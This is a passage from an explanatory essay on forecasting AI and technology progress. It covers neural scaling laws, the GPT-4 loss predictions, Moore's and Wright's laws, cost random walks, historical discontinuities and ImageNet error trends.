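Kay and King accept probabilities where the process behind the outcomes stays the same, or where a long record of outcomes reveals the odds. For them, a trend that kept its slope through several changes of technique, for reasons someone could explain, would count in favour of using it to estimate probabilities. A development that nobody had listed beforehand would count against assigning probabilities. Having given the right probability to a catch-all category would only partly answer their objection, since it would not have helped anyone prepare. Those who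 prefer ranges of probability can learn from both kinds of case, but only if the forecaster fixed the width of the range in advance, since a range from 0 to 100% is never wrong.

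## Scaling laws and the prediction of GPT-4

AI forecasting comes closest to the stable process that Kay and King ask for when developers keep the same technique and only scale it up. They can then train many small models cheaply, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict an expensive model's results before paying to train it. The best-known example is OpenAI's prediction of some of GPT-4's results in 2023. In the three years before that, researchers had to revise the formula even though the technique hadn't changed.

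### A power law for prediction error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 14%.

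Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that when neither data nor training time held the model back, its loss depended on its size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions), and N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 when it is allocated optimally. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%.

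The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the design of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but they pointed out that the formula can't hold forever, because it takes the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly.

### The 2022 formula, with numbers

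Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, this time including the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

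DeepMind had two large models that used about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its predicted loss is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(280 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 × 10^9)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993

Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.941.

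Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison is an imperfect test of the formula, because DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and that change alone improves the loss. It is also limited because these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

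### Why the advice changed

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 2020 paper implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use 1.8 times more data. They instead advised increasing both about 3.2 times. By then several companies had trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each, in line with the earlier advice.

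Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as big gets half as many tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^a, where C is compute and a = β/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, a is close to one half, and size and data should grow together. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a different curve, in which the loss from short training shrank with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for size. On that curve extra training soon brings little benefit, so most new compute should go into bigger models, and they estimated a at 0.73.

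Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. One is that Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for all their models. The learning rate sets how much a model's parameters change at each step, and it normally falls over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues took their figures for shorter training from the middle of longer runs, where the learning rate was still too high, so the results were worse than those of runs planned to end at that point. This made training on less data look worse than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

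The other reason is that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the 2022 models had more than 500 million. The trend bends slightly at larger sizes, so a line fitted to tiny models gives wrong predictions for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their law might still overestimate the best model size for large compute budgets.

The two papers also counted parameters differently, which matters most for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters. With the 2020 paper's vocabulary, these make up nearly a third of all parameters in a transformer with 12 layers of width 768, but only about 5% in one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

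Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations directly by training two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, following the 2020 law, and the other had 2.8 billion, following their own. The smaller model reached a lower loss. Training both took about 0.3% of the compute used for Gopher. This was therefore resolvable uncertainty in a fairly strict sense, since anyone with enough compute to train Gopher could have run the test first. The forecasters' mistake was to trust the formula, as the technique had not changed.

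### An interval fifty times too narrow

The 2022 law then needed correction too. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the exponent a by three methods and given a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for each. The first two ranges were 0.488 to 0.502 and 0.462 to 0.534. The third, from the formula above, was 0.454 to 0.455, which is far narrower than the other two and overlaps neither.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They dropped five outliers and refitted the formula to the other 240:

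L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap: they drew 240 runs at random from the 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and repeated this 4,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which runs happened to be in the data. They got a = 0.513 with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. An interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

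A researcher who had led the 2022 work then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best fit. In the bootstrap it barely moved from its starting point, so it gave almost the same answer every time. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later repeated the check and got an interval about 0.045 wide around a value of 0.50. The main advice, to scale model size and data together, therefore still held, and only the claimed precision was badly wrong.

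For forecasting, the constants matter too. The third row of this table is a hypothetical model, far larger than the 16-billion-parameter models at the top of the fitted data:

| Model | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
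| Hypothetical: 10 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens | 1.746 | 1.844 |

The two fits give nearly the same prediction for Gopher. But the predicted gain from Chinchilla to the hypothetical model is 0.19 with the first set of constants and 0.13 with the second, about a third less. Some of the gap comes from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Small errors in an exponent distort predictions much more far from the data than near it.

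### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful predictions. For the loss, OpenAI used a formula with compute as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative (this a is unrelated to the exponent above). OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows the point lying on the curve, but gives no numerical error or interval. It also omits GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

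The second prediction was about coding. HumanEval is a set of Python problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^−k

α and k are fitted constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. The logarithm does much of the work. On a problem that needs ten correct steps, the pass rate can jump suddenly, but −ln(pass rate) is just ten times the value for a single step, so if the steps improve smoothly, it does too.

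This method only works if the small models sometimes solve the problem. A model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts, so in practice the developer will record a zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

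OpenAI chose which chart to show and unfortunately gave no error figures. Still, it recorded the coding predictions before training finished, which is better evidence than a backtest, where the forecaster can be influenced by already knowing the answer. OpenAI also had an advantage that most forecasters lack, including anyone predicting a competitor's model. It was partly responsible for the predictability, because it had spent a large part of the project making its training methods behave the same way at every scale.

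In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about someone who took a bet and has to say whether the decision was right given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they got bigger, but GPT-4 did much better than they did. Anyone who had extended the downward trend would have got both the direction and the size of the change wrong. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict.

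### From loss to abilities

Since GPT-4's release, researchers have studied many more tasks, and their results suggest that performance on HumanEval was one of the easier things to predict.

Part of the argument is about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, then suddenly succeed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a different way of scoring can make such a jump disappear, as taking the logarithm does for the ten-step problem. Both seem to be right about some tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that changing the score sometimes removes the jump, but that other researchers have found cases which remain "stubbornly emergent". The dispute may not matter much to a forecaster. If she wants to predict whether a program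 will run, a smooth curve of partial credit helps only if she also knows how partial credit translates into working programs.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Predicting a score requires predicting these probabilities as well as the probability of the right answer. Suppose a model assigns 10% to the right answer and 8% to its strongest rival, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. If a bigger model assigns 20% to the right answer and 25% to the rival, its loss is lower because the right answer has become more probable, but it now gets the question wrong.

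To find out how common such trouble is, Lourie and colleagues checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a smooth curve as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, the scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The curves also depended on seemingly harmless choices. Researchers compare models trained on different datasets by measuring their loss on the same text, and switching that text from web pages to computer code could reverse which dataset looked better. Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and showed three where the groups' curves differed markedly. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean trend, while the other's changed direction.

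I wouldn't read 39% as the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. It comes from one collection of tasks, and on at least one of the three where the groups differed, a reading test called BoolQ, the trend was missing only because the models were too similar. The trend appeared with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may solve some of these problems. But a forecaster has to work with the small models she has, so a trend that shows up only later doesn't help her.

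More recent work is a little more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better scoring reduces the irregularity without removing it. It also describes a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in architecture or in how they split text into tokens. If this finding holds up, some changes of technique would leave the relationship between loss and ability unchanged, and a forecaster would only need a new curve from compute to loss. She couldn't rely on this for a technique that changes what the model learns from.

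### Broken scaling laws

One response to irregular curves is a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws smoothly together. With a single break it is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the result, for example an error rate, and x is whatever is growing, such as data or compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall level, and c₀ is the first slope. The break comes at x = d, where the slope changes by c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. The last bracket is almost exactly 1 when x is well below d, which leaves an ordinary power law, and the slope becomes c₀ + c₁ when x is well above d.

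With enough breaks this formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to old data proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on larger scales left out of the fit. It extrapolated best of five formulas on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. It also worked for reinforcement learning on games, including a program that learned Connect Four, and for a language model trained on human feedback. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can scale smoothly too, though much of what people want from AI lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game.

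The formula works much worse for a break that hasn't happened yet. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they fitted the formula to data that included some models trained on at least 720 examples.

The algebra shows why. Suppose f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, which makes a fairly sharp break. At 200 examples, almost halfway to the break, the last bracket lowers the reducible error by about 0.007%, far less than the ordinary variation between training runs. At 720 examples, it lowers the error by about 42%. Data from before the break therefore contain almost no information about d, c₁ or f, so a forecaster who sees a straight line can't tell whether it will bend.

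### What a prediction interval leaves out

Suppose a developer's largest small model has a loss of 2.70, of which 1.70 is the floor. The reducible part, the remaining 1.00, shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.10, give or take 0.01. She wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times more compute. The reducible part should fall to 10,000^−0.10, or 0.40, which gives a loss of 2.10. If the exponent is really 0.09 or 0.11, the loss will be 2.14 or 2.06. She can widen this range a little to account for random variation between runs and doubt about the floor, which gives her a prediction interval.

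The interval accounts for noise and errors in the constants but assumes that the formula is right. If the slope halves after the first hundredfold increase in compute, the reducible part falls to 100^−0.10 × 100^−0.05, or about 0.50, and the loss ends up at 2.20, well outside the interval. More small runs wouldn't have helped, because they would have narrowed the interval around 2.10.

A forecaster can account for some of this model uncertainty by fitting several formulas and seeing how far their predictions differ. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting one best curve when extrapolation is inherently uncertain, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. This is an improvement, but the result still depends on which curves the forecaster thought possible and how likely she considered each one. For a break in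 the trend beyond her data, she has to make those choices mostly by judgement.

A new technique is harder to include because it may add an input that is missing from the curves. For example, a formula for loss as a function of training compute has no term for the compute used to answer questions, which became important with reasoning models. The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* calls scaling laws "highly predictive" of capabilities, but only over a limited range of extrapolation, and says that simple scaling laws sometimes fail.

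An 80% interval from a scaling-law fit has an 80% chance of containing the result only if the formula and the technique both hold. The scaling runs provide very little evidence about how likely that is, so the developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as how often earlier trends have broken.

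## Moore's law and other long technology trends

Technologies with long records are the easiest ones in which to study how often trends break, and computing has one of the longest records. Engineers changed the basic component of computers several times during the twentieth century, yet the price of a calculation kept falling. This is probably the best evidence that a trend can continue after the technique behind it is replaced.

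### From relays to integrated circuits

The first automatic computers calculated with electromagnetic switches called relays. In the 1940s engineers turned to vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts. Transistors, which do the same in a small piece of solid material, replaced tubes in the late 1950s. From the 1960s manufacturers put many transistors on one chip, the integrated circuit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 famous machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points rose fairly smoothly through every change of component. Kurzweil called integrated circuits the fifth paradigm of computing, counting electromechanical calculators as the first, and expected a sixth to continue the curve.

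Up close, the changes were less smooth. The Harvard Mark I, which used relays and rotating shafts and began operating in 1944, did about three additions a second. ENIAC, completed less than two years later with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, did about 5,000. If speed doubled every two years, that gain would take more than twenty years. The economist William Nordhaus, whose 2007 history of computing costs starts with calculation by hand, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Citing such work, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) suggests that a constant exponential rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. So the price of computing kept falling after tubes replaced relays, but at a different rate. A forecaster in 1935 who extended the trend from mechanical calculators would have predicted far too little progress,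 as the analyst of 2010 would have with training compute.

The early data also need some caution. Many of the first machines were one of a kind, so comparing ENIAC with a personal computer means choosing a price for a government project and converting both machines' work into a common unit. A list of famous machines leaves out most of the slow, late and overpriced ones. This selection can't explain a rise this large, but it may well make it look smoother than it was.

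Moore's law is the best-measured part of the record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time later lengthened to 18 months and then to two years. Moore had tracked several quantities, including logic speed and the number of pins, as Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The number of transistors turned out to fit a neat curve, which the American semiconductor industry later adopted in its official technology roadmap.

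Moore's law was partly a target. Chipmakers and their suppliers knew when the next generation was due, and could start on a new manufacturing method before the old one reached its limits. Such planning is a good reason to expect a trend to survive changes of method, but it doesn't apply to quantities that no industry plans around.

### When clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, the power used per square millimetre of chip stays constant. Each generation of chips could therefore hold more transistors and run faster without getting hotter. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without making the leakage worse. Faster chips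 would have overheated, so manufacturers largely stopped raising the clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes per second) and put several processors on each chip instead.

Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 33 MHz in 1990 and at about 3 GHz by the end of 2002. In 2014 it ran at about 4 GHz, whereas extrapolating the earlier growth rate would have given a forecast of more than 200 GHz.

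The number of transistors per chip kept growing throughout. The clock-speed forecast failed because it assumed voltage could keep falling. Engineers had been warning about heat for some years. This was model uncertainty, and hardly radical uncertainty, since people could describe the outcome in advance.

The break affected some programs more than others. Programs that must run one step at a time stopped getting much faster. But training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that many processors can do at the same time, so it could still benefit from the extra transistors. A forecaster who knew in 2002 that clock speeds would stall could easily have concluded, wrongly, that AI would stall too.

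### Cost as a random walk

Computing might be an exception, so Farmer and Lafond, two researchers at Oxford, tested how well such trends predict in general. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then backtested the trends by forecasting from every past date the records allowed.

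Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the forecaster projects from this year's higher price and doesn't expect a return to the old trend line.

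To forecast t years ahead, she takes the average change over the past m years and adds it t times to today's value. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. The t future shocks add up, with a variance of tK². Her estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and because she uses it t times, it contributes t²K²/m. The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose she has data on six yearly changes, so m = 6. One year ahead, the bracket is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17. Three years ahead it is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, and six years ahead it is 6 + 36/6 = 12. Multiplying the square roots of these by the yearly noise K gives standard errors of about 1.1K, 2.1K and 3.5K. At short range most of the error comes from new shocks. At six years, which is as far ahead as her data reach back, new shocks and her uncertainty about the true rate contribute equally, and beyond that her uncertainty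 about the rate contributes more.

These figures assume she knows K. If she has to estimate it from the same six changes, the expected squared error, measured against her estimate, grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), here 5/3. Shocks also tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. The table gives the standard error in multiples of the yearly noise. Its last column uses Farmer and Lafond's formula for persistent shocks, which is only approximate for such a short record.

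| Years ahead | Noise known | Noise estimated | Noise estimated, shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated that costs fell about 10% a year, with yearly noise of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. If a forecaster had only six yearly changes to work from, the central forecast for six years ahead would be 55% of today's cost. One standard error on either side gives a range of 33% to 92% with the first column, but 23% to 131% with the last, so the forecaster couldn't be confident that panels would get cheaper. The real record had 33 yearly changes, and from it Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

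In their main backtest, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as their formula predicts, but when they assumed independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. They corrected this by choosing the degree of persistence that best matched the observed errors. Estimates of persistence from the individual series were much lower on average, so the width of the error bars is partly fitted to the results. The way the errors grew over time is better evidence for the formula, because a single adjustable number had to fit all 20 horizons.

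Some of the cost records contain sharp changes of trend, and the test includes the forecast errors these caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". This is a serious answer to the worry about paradigm changes, but they did not separate the forecasts that crossed a change of technique from the rest, so small errors during long stable periods could mask much larger errors at the changes.

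Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals forecast by this method. This newer evidence adds only a little, because they cite earlier work for the finding and do not repeat the global test, and 95% intervals are wide.

Baumgärtner and Farmer show how a cost trend can flatten without any change of technique. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who looked only at the total cost would notice this problem late. Solar power has no such obstacle so far, because the panels and the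 other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, and they forecast about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

### Wright's law

The passage of time doesn't make anything cheaper by itself. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on experience:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^−w

B and w are constants. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested Wright's law and five others on 62 technologies. One of the others was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

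Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year while cost falls at 10%. Wright's law then fits with an exponent of 0.10/0.30, or one third, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about a fifth. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports almost the same exponent, 0.34, for the cost of launching a kilogram into space. Because that curve covers a whole product category, it includes leaps between generations of the technology, but it is a fit to past launches and not a tested forecast.

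The laws give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If it drops from 30% to 10% in the example, cost falls by only 3.3% a year under Wright's law but still by 10% under Moore's. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if their deployment kept growing at its present rate, so that growth has to slow. Under plausible scenarios, Wright's law then gives a cost for solar power in 2050 of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour instead of $8.

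AI has a similar problem. Effective compute grows partly because spending on hardware grows, by a factor of about 2.5 a year according to the DeepMind paper. Ten more years at that rate would multiply spending by more than 9,000. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in effective compute assumes either that spending will grow that much or that something else will make up the difference.

Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict. Knowing how predictable a technology is therefore helps a forecaster more than choosing between Moore's and Wright's laws.

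### How often progress jumps

Cost forecasts are little help in estimating how often a new technique produces a sudden jump in progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for such jumps in 38 historical trends. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

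Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. For 12 trends, or 32%, AI Impacts judged that a jump of more than a hundred years was also a clear departure from a well-established trend. Ten events produced all of these jumps.

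The 32% is best read as a rough upper limit, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It started from about ninety suggested cases, many of them from the public. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" jumps in 50 technologies. It estimates a rate of 8% under AI Impacts' stricter test, assuming that a third of the 12 would pass.

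Even when people agree on which cases count as jumps, the base rate depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which suggests a chance of about 1% over a decade. But it found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. At that rate, a field that produces 50 new data points in a decade would have about an even chance of at least one jump, if the points are independent. The choice of unit matters a lot for AI because developers set records often.

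Jumps were most common in measures that few people were trying to improve for their own sake. Of 16 product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, 13 had a jump of more than ten years. Of six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, only two had such a jump, and neither exceeded a hundred years. This is probably because competitors have already made the easy improvements in anything customers pay for, while a single patron can decide to build an enormous tower. The samples are small, but they suggest a forecaster should expect steadier progress in what users want than in an isolated technical feature.

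Some trends also continued without a jump when the underlying technique changed. The capacity of telecommunications links, measured by bandwidth times distance, never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at its earlier rate between 1840 and 2015, although engineers replaced copper with optical fibre in that period. The ratings of the best chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018, though AlphaGo may have been one in Go.

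Whether progress counts as a jump can depend on the curve one expects it to follow. The tonnage of British warships made eleven jumps if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one fits a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply. A new technique can also change the rate of later progress. After a new family of superconductors appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. AI Impacts counted only jumps forward, so its figures would not include a slowdown like that of clock speeds.

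### From the price of computing to the abilities of AI

These records support forecasts of the price of computation better than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. One reason is survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to exclude 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to exclude it. For several decades, American experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three.

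Collections of long technology trends rarely include technologies that people abandoned early. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, and most of *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* comes from a search for long series in reputable sources. An AI technique that researchers gave up after six years would appear in neither. Someone forecasting from a current AI trend doesn't know whether it will last as long as the trends in these collections.

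Cost per unit is also an unusually consistent measure over time. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and a tonne of ammonia is the same thing in any year. AI benchmarks are less consistent because researchers replace them when systems approach the maximum score.

The best electronic components have mostly improved in jumps, with little change in between, even though the industry is known for steady progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records to track the level that only the top 1% of products reached on specifications such as memory clock speed. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Across 29 hand-picked specifications, 78% of the periods of substantial advance lasted a single year.

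M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the years of these advances for 204 specifications. Adding 20 facts about the products and manufacturers on the market made the forecasts worse. Even the simpler model, which used only the history of the frontier, had a Brier score of 0.0980. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, so giving every case a 10.9% chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975. That guess requires knowing the frequency beforehand, but the model clearly had little advantage over a constant guess. Forecasters may still be able to predict the average rate of advances over a decade without being able to predict the year of the next one.

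AI series are also short. With three yearly changes (m = 3), the denominator of the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is zero and the expected squared error is infinite. Measuring more often does little to improve the estimate of the trend, because the average rate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier progress, which is discouraging for forecasting a field that moves as fast as AI.

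The best reply is that a forecaster can predict a rate of progress without knowing which technique will produce it. Farmer and Lafond forecast without any information about how each technology works, and Kurzweil's curve continued through components that nobody could have described at its start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from AI. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, without needing to know how that program would work. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception and say that most earlier forecasts of AI progress were not very effective, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer.

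A rate of improvement might persist because, when many companies earn money by improving the same quantity, some of them work on alternatives before the leading technique reaches its limit. The overall trend can then be steadier than progress within any one technique. This is the kind of reason Kay and King ask for, and it applies well to the price of computation. It requires a workable alternative and continued investment, neither of which is certain.

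A predictable rate of progress is only part of a forecast of AI capabilities. Someone who uses compute trends to predict when AI will reach human level also has to know how much compute that will take. For chess, Russell and Norvig had an equivalent figure in Kasparov's rating.

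## Deep learning, image recognition and Go, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2016, deep neural networks came to dominate image recognition and the board game Go. Researchers had kept public records of progress in both fields, and each had a human benchmark, as chess had in Kasparov's rating. We can therefore check how well a forecaster would have done by extending those records.

### Image recognition before and after AlexNet

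From 2010, research teams competed each year in the ImageNet challenge. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the program then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

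The winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). The winning entries applied this older statistical method for separating categories to picture features that people designed by hand. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across a picture and learns from training examples which patterns the filters should detect. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that no team entered a deep learning model in the first two years, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

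| Year | Winning error | Winner's technique | Straight line through 2010 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep network (AlexNet) | 23.4% |
| 2013 | About 12% | Deep network | 21.0% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network (GoogLeNet) | 18.6% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep network (ResNet) | 16.2% |

The straight-line forecast for 2012 was about 7 percentage points too high, and the line would not have reached AlexNet's error rate until about 2015. Other simple extrapolations would have given nearly the same forecast for 2012. Assuming that the error falls by a constant percentage each year gives 23.6%, and assuming that its reciprocal (1 divided by the error) rises by a constant amount each year gives 23.8%.

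AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equalled three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the formula used. Assuming a straight-line trend, AlexNet made nearly four years of progress in one year. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it leaves AlexNet, one of the best-known breaks in the history of AI, out of its totals.

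The three formulas disagree far more about the long run. One trained person who took the test got 5.1% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. A forecaster asking in 2011 when programs would match that error rate would have got about 2020 from the straight line, 2029 from the constant percentage and 2059 from the reciprocal. Programs beat that error rate in 2015. All three formulas fit the first two years perfectly, as almost any formula with two constants would.

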